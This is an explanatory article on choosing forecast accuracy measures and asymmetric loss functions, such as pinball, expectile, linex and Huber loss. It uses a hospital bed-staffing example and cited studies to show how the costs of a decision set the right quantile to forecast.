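# Choosing forecast accuracy measures that match the decision: asymmetric penalties for over- and under-prediction

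## What accuracy measures reward, and why they can disagree

A forecast accuracy measure summarizes the gap between forecasts and outcomes as a single number, which organizations use to track whether their forecasts are improving and to choose between models. Most familiar measures penalize a forecast that is ten units too low as much as one that is ten units too high, but the two errors often have different consequences for the people who act on the forecast. A hospital that staffs too few beds has to turn patients away or find nurses at short notice, while one that staffs too many pays for idle hours. If a missing bed costs the hospital four times as much as an idle one, a measure that weights the two equally does not reflect the hospital's costs.

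### From a distribution to a single number

A point forecast is a single number, such as 100 beds. A predictive distribution gives a probability for every possible outcome. The hospital's distribution might be a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, which means there is about a two-thirds probability that it will need between 80 and 120 beds tomorrow.

A forecaster who has a distribution but must report one number has to choose a summary of it. The mean is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The median is the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. A quantile is the value that the outcome stays below with a stated probability, so the median is the 0.5 quantile. For the hospital, the mean and the median are both 100 because a bell curve is symmetric. The 0.8 quantile is about 117, so 117 staffed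 beds are enough on four days out of five.

Many quantities have asymmetric distributions. Daily rainfall and sales of a slow-moving product, for example, are small on most days and very large on a few, and those few days pull the mean well above the median. It therefore matters a great deal whether a forecast gives the mean or the median, and which accuracy measure is used to score it.

### The standard measures and the forecasts that minimise them

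Write x for the forecast, y for the outcome and e = y − x for the error. A positive error is an under-prediction (the outcome came in above the forecast) and a negative one an over-prediction. Many texts use the opposite sign. A score averages some penalty over many cases, and lower is better. The usual penalties are:

- squared error, e², whose average is the mean squared error;
- absolute error, |e|;
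- absolute percentage error, |e| / y, for outcomes above zero;
- relative error, |e| / x, which divides by the forecast instead of the outcome.

Many publications report the square root of the mean squared error. According to *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022), a guide for machine learning and insurance work, they do so because the root has the same unit as the outcome. Taking the root does not change how models rank on a given set of cases.

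The most common accuracy measure varies by profession. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) reviewed the 2008 volumes of leading journals and found that squared error was the most common measure. In *Monthly Weather Review*, 58 of the 63 articles that evaluated forecasts used it. Businesses more often use absolute percentage error. In three surveys published between 1995 and 2007, which Gneiting also collected, 44 to 52 percent of respondents used it and only 6 to 10 percent used squared error.

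A small example shows the consequences of these habits. A clinic admits 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 patients on five days, and three forecasters each use one number as their forecast for every day.

| Forecast for every day | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Mean absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the mean) | 10.0 | 2.4 | 99% |
| 3 (the median) | 11.0 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 2 | 14.0 | 2.4 | 53% |

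Each forecast ranks first on exactly one measure because of how the measures are calculated. The average squared error of a forecast equals the variance of the outcomes plus the squared distance between the forecast and their mean. A forecaster can't change the variance, so reporting the mean minimizes the average squared error.

Raising the forecast slightly from 3 reduces the absolute error on the two days with higher outcomes and increases it by the same amount on each of the other three. Moving the forecast towards the side with more outcomes lowers the total absolute error until the forecast reaches the median. The median doesn't depend on how far out the busiest day lies. If the clinic had admitted 100 patients that day instead of 10, the mean would rise to 22 and the median would still be 3.

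Percentage error uses the same counting but weights each outcome by 1/y. The day with one patient then counts as much as ten days with ten patients, and the balance point drops to 2. In general, Gneiting proves, the best forecast under this measure is the median of a reweighted distribution whose density is proportional to f(y)/y, where f is the original density. The downward pull also shows in the size of the possible errors, since a positive forecast that is too low can never be off by more than 100 percent, while one that is too high can be off by any percentage.

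The hospital's forecasters would score best by forecasting 100 beds under squared or absolute error, but about 96 under percentage error (assuming the hospital always needs at least one bed). Percentage error, the measure businesses use most, would therefore push the staffing figure down in a hospital where having too few beds is the worse mistake.

The gap widens as distributions become more lopsided. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), a commentary on forecasts that have to add up across stores or products, uses the example of a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 1, which has a long right tail. The best forecast is 2 for squared error, 1.678 for absolute error and 0.693, about a third of the mean, for percentage error. For two independent products with this demand, the best percentage-error forecast of combined sales is 2.674, but the best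 forecasts for each product add up to only 1.386. Under squared error, the best separate forecasts always add up to the best total because means add. Requiring store forecasts to add up to the regional one therefore conflicts with grading them by percentage error.

### The statistician, the optimist and the pessimist

Gneiting's simulation shows that collecting forecasts before choosing a measure can be badly misleading. The quantity to forecast is the daily value of a volatile asset, Y = Z², where Z is drawn each day from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². Tomorrow's variance is 0.20 times today's Z², plus 0.75 times today's variance, plus 0.05, so large values tend to follow large values. The asset's long-run average value is 1.

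Three people forecast it one day ahead, for 100,000 days. The statistician knows the whole process and the current σ², and reports the true mean, σ². The optimist says 5 every day, and the pessimist says 0.05. In the fourth row of the results below, the statistician knows in advance which measure Gneiting will apply. Percentage errors appear as ratios, so 1.00 means 100 percent.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
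|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Statistician, told the measure | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Setting aside the last row for now, the statistician has the lowest squared error, as she should. But the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error than she does, 0.96 against 0.97, and his percentage error is about eighteen times smaller than hers. The optimist has the lowest relative error. So three of the four measures rank someone who ignores all the information ahead of someone who has all of it.

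She loses on absolute error because she forecasts the mean, and expected absolute error is lowest at the median. The square of a draw from a bell curve is strongly skewed, and its median is only 0.455σ². Her forecast is more than twice that, and the asset ends up below it on roughly 68 days in 100. The pessimist forecasts close to zero, so he misses by roughly the value of the asset, which averages 1. His average error comes out slightly below 1, which narrowly beats hers.

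The other two columns divide the error, one by the outcome and the other by the forecast. The outcomes are squares of bell-curve draws, which often land extremely close to zero, and dividing by them produces the scores in the hundreds of thousands. Lower forecasts keep these scores smaller. Relative error instead favors higher forecasts, because it divides by the forecast. An overshoot can never score more than 1, which protects the optimist, while relative error divides each of the pessimist's misses by 0.05, multiplying it by twenty.

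In the fourth row she knows no more about the asset than before, but she announces the number that minimises the expected score, which is σ² for squared error, 0.455σ² for absolute error and 2.366σ² for relative error. For percentage error she announces 0.0000000001. This version of the forecaster, which Gneiting calls "Mr. Bayes", beats or ties all the others on every measure. But the percentage-error forecast is practically zero every day, which is of no use to anyone who wants to know what the asset will be worth.

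The alternative to disclosing the measure is to ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean or a stated quantile, and grade forecasts with a score that this quantity minimises on average. Such a score is called consistent for that quantity. A request for a "best prediction" neither discloses the measure nor specifies a quantity, so different forecasters will interpret it differently. Even experienced organisations have this problem. Gneiting cites plans by the US Census Bureau to check its population estimates against the 2010 census with five accuracy measures, including root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. He calls it impossible to minimise both at once, because each is minimised by a different number.

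Something similar happens with real data. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) compared a statistical model's one-step-ahead forecasts of infectious disease counts with naive methods that use hardly any information. One of the naive methods did best on absolute error and percentage error. The model's forecasts were means, which probably put it at the same disadvantage as the statistician. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) reports that papers at leading machine learning venues still use percentage error on series where it is plainly unsuitable.

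The measures do not usually disagree this much. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large empirical study of how forecasting methods rank on average, found only small discrepancies between the common measures. That is some reassurance for someone choosing among them for well-behaved data. It is much weaker evidence for a user who faces unequal consequences from over- and under-prediction, because the measures can agree with one another even if none of them accounts for a missing bed being worse than an idle one.

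### Quality and value

In *What Is a Good Forecast*, an essay on weather forecasting, Murphy (1993) distinguished the quality of forecasts, or how closely they match what happened, from their value, the economic or other benefit people gain by using them to make decisions. He added a third kind of goodness, the match between what forecasters believe and what they announce. He also noted that the relationship between quality and value is nonlinear, and that value may even fall as quality rises if quality is measured too narrowly.

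The website of the World Meteorological Organization's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* gives three examples of forecasts whose accuracy scores don't match their usefulness. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is nearly always right but changes nobody's plans. A model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but over the wrong towns scores poorly on most standard measures, yet it can be very valuable to whoever writes the public forecast. Failing to predict fog at an airport has such serious consequences that forecasters may be justified in deliberately predicting fog too often, which squared-error scores penalize heavily.

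The same forecast can also be valuable to one user and useless to another. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) examined forecasts by the European weather centre ECMWF of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day in Europe in summer 2014. For users whose protective measures were either very cheap or very expensive compared with the loss they prevented, the centre's single high-resolution forecast was no more useful than knowing how often such rain usually falls. The centre's ensemble, which uses many model runs to estimate the probability of rain, was more valuable at every ratio of cost to loss and helped a wider range of users.

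*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) proves that each farmer does at least as well on average with well-calibrated probabilities as with a forecast reduced to a single outcome. Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 30 percent chance happen 30 percent of the time.

Large gains in accuracy can also add little profit. In *When Forecast Accuracy Fails* (2026), a study of trading with a storage battery, one price forecast had a mean absolute error 53 percent lower than another's but raised earnings only from 99.2 to 99.7 percent of what perfect foresight would have earned. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared two weather models with similar standard scores on a simulated choice of whether to protect crops from frost. Which model led to lower costs depended on the temperature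 at which the crop dies.

An accuracy measure is useful only to the extent that it reflects what someone will do with the forecast. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026), a set of principles for forecasts aimed at small farmers, proposes that forecasters name at least one valuable decision that their forecast could change when it arrives. A forecast that matters mainly for choosing seed has to reach farmers when they are buying seed.

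The choice of a measure should start with the decision. The hospital must settle on a number of beds, and it knows that a missing bed costs four times as much as an idle one. It still has to turn those costs into a score, such as the pinball loss, which penalizes under- and over-prediction at different rates per unit, and tell the forecasters about it before they start.

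## Turning the costs of a decision into a penalty for forecast errors

Many people who use forecasts must decide either how much of something to provide, such as beds, stock or generating capacity, or whether to take a precaution, such as gritting a road before a frost. In both cases, simple arithmetic on the costs gives a rule for choosing the best number to act on and a penalty for scoring forecasts by what their errors cost.

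### How much to provide

Researchers call the choice of a quantity the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must order copies before knowing how many people will want one. The seller loses a sale for each copy short and throws away each copy left over. In 1888, long before the problem had that name, the economist Francis Edgeworth used the same idea to work out how much cash a bank should hold to cover its customers' withdrawals.

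The hospital faces the same problem with beds. Suppose it staffs x beds and then needs y. It pays an under-cost, c_u, for every missing bed and an over-cost, c_o, for every idle one:

- if y is above x, the cost is c_u × (y − x);
- if y is at or below x, the cost is c_o × (x − y).

If the cost of one idle bed is counted as 1, c_o is 1 and c_u is 4. To find the cheapest x, the hospital can start with a low number and repeatedly decide whether to staff one more bed. F(x) is the probability that it needs x beds or fewer.

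1. With probability F(x), nobody needs the extra bed, and it adds c_o to the cost.
2. With probability 1 − F(x), a patient does need it, and it saves c_u.
3. On average the extra bed therefore changes the cost by c_o F(x) − c_u (1 − F(x)), which equals (c_u + c_o) F(x) − c_u.
4. That change is a saving as long as F(x) is below c_u / (c_u + c_o), and an expense once F(x) is above it.

The hospital should keep adding beds until F(x) reaches c_u / (c_u + c_o). This ratio is the asymmetry level, τ, so the cheapest number of beds is the quantile at τ. Because F never falls as x rises, adding beds beyond this point can't lower the expected cost.

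For the hospital, τ is 4/5, or 0.8. The 0.8 quantile of a bell curve lies 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 100 + 0.84 × 20, or 116.8 beds. The expected costs below exclude what the hospital would spend if it knew tomorrow's need in advance.

| Beds staffed | Average missing beds | Average idle beds | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 (best for percentage error) | 10.1 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
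| 100 (the median) | 8.0 | 8.0 | 39.9 |
| 116.8 (the 0.8 quantile) | 2.2 | 19.1 | 28.0 |
| 130 | 0.6 | 30.6 | 32.9 |

Staffing 116.8 beds costs 30 percent less than staffing the median, even though it leaves about 19 beds idle on an average day.

Dividing the cost by c_u + c_o gives a penalty of τ × e for an under-prediction and (1 − τ) × |e| for an over-prediction, where e is the error, y − x. This is the pinball loss, which economists also call lin-lin because it is linear on both sides of zero. Dividing every cost by the same number doesn't change how forecasts rank, so a hospital that grades forecasts by pinball loss at 0.8 ranks them by its own costs. Multiplying the score by c_u + c_o converts it back to a cost, so an average pinball loss of 5.6 means an average cost of 5 × 5.6, or 28.

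*Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) gives the expected cost for any normal forecast. At the best quantity it is (c_u + c_o) × σ × φ(z), where σ is the standard deviation, z is the number of standard deviations between the mean and the τ quantile, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z. For the hospital that is 5 × 20 × 0.28 = 28. At the mean the height is 0.399, which gives the 39.9 in the table. Both expected costs are proportional to σ, so choosing the right quantile saves the same 30 percent whatever the value of σ. If the hospital kept staffing the median, it would have to cut σ from 20 to 14 to save as much.

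Small errors in the quantity add little to the expected cost. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the newsvendor problem, gives the extra cost of a wrong quantity as (c_u + c_o) times the area between the curve F and the level τ, measured from the best quantity to the chosen one. Near the best quantity, that area is a thin triangle. Staffing 111 beds instead of 116.8 raises the expected cost only from 28.0 to 29.3, so the hospital can manage with rough estimates of c_u and c_o, whether it takes them from its accounts or from past staffing choices.

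The 16.8 beds above the mean are a deliberate bias. Granger (2001), in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, a reprint of a 1969 paper, observed that costs in economics and management are unlikely to be quadratic and are often asymmetric. He suggested adding a constant to the usual forecast, an approach he described as useful but suboptimal.

Adding a constant margin to the forecast is right if the forecast distribution is normal and the uncertainty never changes. Christoffersen and Diebold extended Granger's result to changing uncertainty and showed that the margin has to grow and shrink with it. A hospital that always adds 16.8 beds would therefore add too few when uncertainty is high and too many when it is low.

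| Uncertainty (σ) | Always add 16.8 beds | Add nothing | Add the right margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 7.0 (4.2 beds) |
| 20 | 28.0 | 39.9 | 28.0 (16.8 beds) |
| 30 | 43.8 | 59.8 | 42.0 (25.2 beds) |

On a quiet, predictable day, the constant margin costs more than no margin. A hospital that pads every forecast by the same amount can therefore lose money on such days, so it needs to forecast the uncertainty as well as the mean.

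### Whether to act

The standard model of a yes-or-no decision has two costs. Protecting against an event costs C whether or not the event happens, while not protecting costs L if it happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the event has probability p, not protecting costs p × L on average, so protecting is cheaper when p is greater than C/L, the cost–loss ratio. Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which the user should take whenever the forecast probability is above 0.1. This rule has the lowest average cost even though most of those precautions may turn out to be unnecessary.

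The corresponding score is the average cost per forecast. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, calculates it by adding C for each hit or false alarm and L for each miss, then dividing the total by the number of forecasts.

The rule depends on the probabilities being well calibrated. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions without consistent critical* (2026) derives the same threshold for treating icy roads, but only for perfectly calibrated forecasts, and doesn't use it to decide when to act. Instead, it reports the highest value that any tested probability threshold achieved at each cost–loss ratio. This is an upper limit on the value a road authority could expect, because the authority has to pick its threshold before the winter starts.

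Protection also rarely prevents the whole loss. In *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025), crews who clear ice from power lines in advance avoid only part of the damage, so the probability threshold for acting becomes the cost of acting divided by the avoidable loss. If a precaution costs 20 and the event would cost 100, the threshold is 0.2 when the precaution prevents all of the damage and 0.4 when it prevents half. A user who divides by the full loss in the second case will act too often. In the paper's worked example, a policy based on how often ice usually forms has an expected cost of $69,064. Acting on the model's probabilities lowers that to $51,913, and perfect foresight would lower it to $39,055, so the forecast achieves about 57 percent of the possible saving.

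Deciding whether to act and deciding how much to provide are closely related. Suppose the hospital can open an overflow ward at a cost of 10, and loses 50 if the ward is shut on a day when it needs more than 120 beds. The forecast puts the chance of needing more than 120 beds at 0.16, which is below the cost–loss ratio of 0.2, so the ward should stay shut. The forecast's 0.8 quantile gives the same answer because it is 116.8 beds, which is below 120.

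The answers agree because the two mistakes have the same relative costs as an idle bed and a missing one. Opening the ward when it isn't needed wastes 10. Leaving it shut when it is needed costs 50, which is 40 more than the hospital would have paid to open it. The ratio is four to one again, and in general τ equals 1 − C/L.

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, prove a more general version of this link. The pinball loss is the equally weighted sum of the penalties for all the yes-or-no decisions between the forecast and the outcome. If the hospital staffs 117 beds and needs 127, it has wrongly decided not to staff ten beds, and each of those mistakes adds a penalty of 4.

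### Penalties that grow faster than the error

The pinball loss penalizes the tenth missing bed as much as the first. That is reasonable if the hospital fills each gap with an agency nurse at a fixed price, but less so if the first few gaps mean some overtime and the next twenty mean turning ambulances away. Two other common penalties grow faster than the error. In the table below, μ is the mean of the forecast.

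| Penalty | Under-prediction (e above 0) | Over-prediction (e below 0) | Best forecast | Hospital beds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball | τ e | −(1 − τ) e | τ quantile | 116.8 at τ = 0.8 |
| Asymmetric squared error | τ e² | (1 − τ) e² | τ expectile | 111.0 at τ = 0.8 |
| Linex | exp(ae) − ae − 1 | exp(ae) − ae − 1 | μ + aσ²/2, if normal | 110.0 at a = 0.05 |

**Asymmetric squared error** makes an error of twenty beds four times as bad as an error of ten in the same direction. It suits decisions where each extra bed of error costs steadily more than the last. The forecast that minimizes it is called an expectile. The 0.8 expectile is the number of beds at which 0.8 times the average shortfall equals 0.2 times the average excess. Both averages count days without a shortfall or excess as zero. At 111.0 beds the hospital has on average 3.7 missing and 14.6 idle, a ratio of one to four. Unlike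 the quantile, which balances how often the two errors happen, the expectile balances their average sizes. At τ = 0.5 the expectile is the mean.

The expectile depends on the sizes of the errors, so it shifts when extreme values change, as the mean does, while the 0.8 quantile stays the same. This also makes its score sensitive to outliers. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) notes that quadratic loss gives disproportionate weight to large errors, while pinball loss grows only in proportion to them. That weight is appropriate if very large errors really are disproportionately expensive, but if they mostly come from faulty records, a few bad entries can decide which model ranks first.

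Statisticians used to complain that expectiles had no intuitive meaning. Ehm and his coauthors gave them one with the example of Eve, an investor who can pay a fixed price for a share in a start-up's uncertain profits. She pays 50 percent tax on any gain and can't deduct any loss, so she should invest only if the 1/3 expectile of her forecast is above the price. If her forecast for the payout is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, she should pay no more than 94.5. The threshold is an expectile because Eve's gain or loss grows with the distance between the payout and the price. For someone who bets a fixed sum on whether the payout will exceed the price, that distance is irrelevant, and the right threshold is a quantile.

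**Linex loss** grows roughly linearly in one direction and exponentially in the other. The economist Hal Varian introduced it in a 1975 paper on valuing real estate, and Arnold Zellner used it in 1986 for Bayesian estimation and prediction. When the parameter a is above zero, the exponential side applies to under-predictions. The size of a sets how quickly the penalty rises, and when a is close to zero the penalty behaves almost like squared error. The ratio between the penalties for under- and over-predictions of the same size changes with the size of the error, as the values for a = 0.05 show.

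| Size of error | Penalty if too low | Penalty if too high | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 beds | 0.15 | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| 20 beds | 0.72 | 0.37 | 2.0 |
| 40 beds | 4.39 | 1.14 | 3.9 |
| 60 beds | 16.09 | 2.05 | 7.8 |

Linex suits a user for whom small errors in either direction are about equally bad but large errors in one direction are disastrous. It does not suit a user who believes that a missing bed always costs four times as much as an idle one. For a normal forecast, the best value under linex is easy to calculate, which probably explains some of its popularity among theorists. However, the linex margin depends on the variance. If the standard deviation doubles from 20 to 40, the linex margin quadruples from 10 beds to 40, while the pinball margin doubles from 16.8 to 33.7. For outcomes with a heavy right tail, such as lognormal ones, the expected linex loss is infinite whatever the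 forecast, so there is no best forecast.

A modeller can also train a model by minimizing these penalties. van Eijk and Ghosh (2025), in *Bayesian Modal Regression for Forecast Combinations*, show that minimizing each of them is equivalent to fitting a model with a particular asymmetric distribution of errors. For the pinball loss it is the asymmetric Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and two exponential tails of different lengths. The equivalence holds only if the asymmetry is fixed in advance, so the modeller has to set it from the costs of the decision. If software estimates it from the data along with the other parameters, the model forecasts the most likely value instead of the τ quantile, and its forecast no longer depends on the costs.

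### Tolerance bands and caps

Some costs start only after an error passes a certain size, and others stop growing beyond a certain size. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology had to consider both possibilities when it compared its forecasters' predictions of daily maximum temperature with automated ones. It had never told the forecasters which number to report, and it had no costs to work from because the users were the general public. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2021) describes how a Bureau team started from preferences instead. People hardly mind an error of 1°C and do mind one of 4 or 5°C, but an error of 9°C does little more damage to the Bureau's reputation than one of 8°C. The team therefore preferred five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and an error of 4°C. It also preferred an error of 9°C and a perfect forecast to errors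 of 8°C and 4°C.

| Average penalty | Five errors of 1°C | Four perfect forecasts, one error of 4°C | One error of 9°C, one perfect forecast | Errors of 8°C and 4°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Squared error | 1.0 | 3.2 | 40.5 | 40.0 |
| Huber loss | 0.5 | 1.5 | 11.25 | 13.5 |

Absolute error contradicts the first preference and squared error contradicts the second. Huber loss is ½e² for errors up to a limit and grows linearly after that. With a limit of 3°C it agrees with both preferences, and the Bureau adopted it. A good way to test any penalty, including one derived from costs, is to write down a few pairs of error sequences, decide which sequence in each pair is worse, and check whether the penalty agrees.

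The Bureau's team did not consider asymmetric penalties, but Taggart develops an asymmetric version with separate weights and limits for over- and under-predictions. The best forecast under this penalty usually lies between the quantile and the expectile. For the hospital, with a weight of 0.8 on under-predictions and a limit of ten beds in both directions, the best forecast is about 114.3 beds.

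A tolerance band gives no penalty to small errors. Suppose the hospital has five standby beds that it can open at no cost, so it pays only for missing beds beyond the fifth. With the other costs unchanged, the best number to staff falls from 116.8 to 112.9. A simpler kind of band gives a forecast a score of 0 if it is within some distance of the outcome and 1 otherwise. This is easy to explain, but a forecast just outside the band scores as badly as one that is far off.

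A cap limits the penalty itself. In *Soft (Gaussian CDE) regression models and loss functions*, Hernández-Orallo (2012) gives the example of an absolute-error penalty that stops growing once it reaches a maximum. If a neighbouring hospital took any patients beyond the tenth missing bed for free, a shortage could never cost more than 40, and the best number of beds to staff would fall to about 107.7. Caps are realistic whenever someone else, such as an insurer, bears the worst losses. They also remove any incentive to reduce a large shortage slightly, so a public authority may have reason not to use them even when its own accounts would justify it.

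Few of these variants have a simple formula for the best forecast. Hernández-Orallo turns the output of any model that predicts a single number into a normal distribution by estimating how uncertain each prediction is, then searches for the forecast with the lowest expected loss. The user can change the penalty later without retraining the model. His method assumes that the errors are roughly normal, which is a poor assumption for rainfall or slow-moving stock. A user who has a better predictive distribution can draw several thousand outcomes from it, calculate the average cost of each possible action across those outcomes, and choose the action with the lowest average.

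### A penalty that produced the wrong errors

Choosing a standard asymmetric penalty without checking its shape can create a new problem. *Dissatisfaction-considered waiting time prediction for outpatients with interpretable machine learning* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a model for telling patients at a large South Korean hospital how long they would wait. In the endocrinology department, the average wait was about 37 minutes. The staff worried most about estimates that were too short, because patients become annoyed when they wait longer than they were told. So the researchers trained the model with two asymmetric penalties, linex and asymmetric squared error, instead of ordinary squared error. They chose these penalties partly because both are smooth, which their training method required.

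The under-estimates became rarer, as the researchers intended. The over-estimates grew, as the results for asymmetric squared error show.

| Weight on under-estimates | Share of waits under-estimated | Typical size of over-estimates (minutes) | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (symmetric) | 47% | 12.1 | 9.2 |
| 0.8 | 29% | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 20.3 | 7.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.6% | 66.1 | 63.7 |

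The typical error size is a root mean square, so large errors weigh more heavily in it. At a weight of 1.0, over-estimates were not penalized, so training did not discourage predicting a wait an hour too long. But patients who expect a long wait may leave and miss their turn. Neither training penalty had a threshold beyond which an over-estimate was treated as serious.

Shin and his coauthors responded with a second score for choosing between the trained models. It has two parts. One multiplies the share of waits that the model under-estimated by the typical size of those errors. The other does the same for over-estimates of more than 30 minutes, a limit they set after interviewing nurses. Smaller over-estimates don't add to the score. The score was lowest for asymmetric squared error with a weight of 0.8 (6.729), and almost the same for linex with a = 0.8 (6.730). On separate test data,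 the chosen model under-estimated 27 percent of waits, compared with 46 percent for a model trained on ordinary squared error. It over-estimated 4.5 percent of waits by more than 30 minutes, compared with 1 percent for the other model.

The second score is much closer to what the hospital cares about, but it has flaws. An over-estimate of 29 minutes is not penalized, while one of 31 minutes is penalized in full. The choice of limit also matters a lot. Raising it from 30 to 40 minutes changed the best-scoring weight to 0.9 and nearly doubled the share of waits over-estimated by more than half an hour, to 8.8 percent. Because the score multiplies shares by root mean squares, it is not an average of penalties for individual patients, so none of the simple results about quantiles and expectiles apply to it.

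The researchers could have combined both concerns in one penalty from the start, with a steep slope for under-estimates, a gentle one for over-estimates of up to 30 minutes, and a steeper one for larger over-estimates. Training and selection would then have had the same objective.

### Costs that depend on more than the error

All the penalties so far, except the one for the overflow ward, depend only on the gap between forecast and outcome. According to *Loss Functions* (International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences, 2008), this is legitimate only if the loss neither changes over time nor depends on the value of the outcome. Many real costs fail one of these conditions.

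When a decision depends on a critical threshold, the harm from a forecast error depends on the level of the outcome. A two-degree error in a forecast of 15°C doesn't matter to a fruit grower, but the same error near freezing can destroy the whole crop. Raeth and Ludwig model the grower's problem with a threshold temperature, somewhere between −4 and 4°C, at or below which unprotected plants die, and treat the plants as safe from three degrees above it. They had to make up plausible costs because they could not find an explicit cost function for any weather-related decision.

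A change of scale solves part of the problem. Ehm and his coauthors show that the τ quantile is still the best forecast if the pinball loss uses g(y) − g(x) in place of y − x, for any function g that never decreases. The user can make g steep where errors are expensive and flat where they are harmless. If g jumps at one temperature and is flat everywhere else, the loss matches the yes-or-no decision of whether to protect the crop.

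The same quantile is right every day only if the ratio between the costs of the two kinds of error stays fixed. If the hospital can staff its first 120 beds with its own nurses but has to hire expensive agency nurses beyond that, the ratio changes at 120 beds. The hospital then has to calculate the expected cost of each staffing level from the whole forecast distribution.

Losses can also have a natural limit. *Residual Value Forecasting Using Asymmetric Cost Functions* (Dress, Lessmann and von Mettenheim, 2017) studies companies that lease cars and have to predict what each car will sell for when it comes back. Over-prediction is the worse error here, because it leads the company to charge too little for the lease. The paper uses pinball, asymmetric squared and linex penalties, and points out that all three allow unlimited losses, although the loss on a single lease is limited. It also notes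 that the penalties don't measure money. Scores based on them are therefore better suited to ranking models than to estimating how much a better model is worth.

The cost of a forecast error in one place can depend on what happens in another. Suppose two hospitals in the same city each staff 117 beds, and one needs 127 while the other needs 107. If nurses can move between them, the errors cancel and cost almost nothing. Scoring each hospital separately gives a penalty of 40 for the ten missing beds and 10 for the ten idle ones. The same problem arises when an authority divides a limited supply among regions, because a forecast that is too high for one region can take supplies from another.

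The penalty can also depend on earlier decisions. The newspaper seller throws away unsold copies every evening, so one day's order doesn't affect the next. A shop that over-orders tinned soup can sell it next week, so the over-cost is small unless the shelves are already full. A nurse's idle hours can't be saved for tomorrow, so the newsvendor model fits hospital staffing better than it fits the shop.

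Earlier warnings can change how people respond to later ones. If residents stop reacting after several false alarms, each unnecessary warning makes the next one less effective, in addition to incurring the cost of the precaution. The best threshold for warning them is then higher than C/L, even if C and L are exactly right for a single storm.

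## Setting how much worse one kind of error is than the other

So far the hospital's ratio of 4 to 1 has been an assumption. In practice an analyst has to estimate it, often without any record of what past errors cost. The analyst can add up the costs from the accounts, work back from a service target, ask the people who make the decision, or infer the ratio from past forecasts. Each method gives a ratio r of the cost of under-prediction to the cost of over-prediction, and the asymmetry level is then τ = r / (1 + r).

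### Adding up the costs

Suppose a shop buys coats for 60 euros, sells them for 100 and clears the leftovers for 50. Each missed sale costs the shop its 40-euro margin and each leftover coat costs it 10 euros, so under-predicting demand by one coat costs four times as much as over-predicting it by one.

That calculation leaves out several costs. Guler, Ng and Xiao, in *Mincer-Zarnovitz Quantile and Expectile Regressions for Forecast Evaluations under Asymmetric Loss Functions*, point out that excess stock raises insurance costs and ties up capital, while a shortage damages goodwill, reputation and future sales. If storing, insuring and financing a leftover coat costs 6 euros, the over-cost rises to 16 and the ratio falls to 2.5. If one disappointed customer in ten never comes back, and each lost customer would have brought in another 500 euros of margin, the under-cost rises to 90 and the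 ratio to 5.6. If half of the disappointed customers would buy a different coat, the under-cost falls. The shop has to guess how many customers it lost, though it can look up what it paid for storage.

The calculation should include only costs that change with one more or one fewer unit. Suppose a hospital pays 300 euros per bed for a planned nursing shift and 1,500 for an agency nurse called in at short notice. Staffing one bed too many wastes 300 euros. Staffing one too few costs an extra 1,200, because the hospital would have paid 300 for a planned shift anyway. Under-prediction is therefore four times as costly as over-prediction. Using the full cost of a bed-day instead, say 900 euros including the building and heating, would triple the cost of over-prediction and lower the ratio to 1.3, even though the hospital pays for the building whether or not it staffs the bed.

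The main weakness of this method is that accounts record what an organization spent but leave out most of the harm its shortages caused other people. A hospital's accounts include an agency nurse's pay but not a patient's six-hour wait in a corridor. A ratio taken only from the accounts will therefore often be too low.

### Working back from a service target

Many organizations already have a target, such as having enough beds on 95 percent of days. This target is a quantile, with τ = 0.95, so it implies that the penalty per bed for under-prediction is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, times the penalty for over-prediction.

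| Share of days with enough beds | Implied ratio | Beds staffed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 116.8 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 125.6 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 132.9 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 146.5 |

Deriving the ratio from a service target is the quickest method, and it needs no cost data. However, people tend to choose targets because they are round numbers or because other organizations use them. A manager who is happy with 95 percent may not agree that one missing bed is as bad as 19 idle ones. Raising the target from 95 to 99 percent multiplies the ratio by about five, though the change sounds small. Before using a target to set a score, the analyst should convert it into a ratio and ask the manager whether the ratio seems reasonable.

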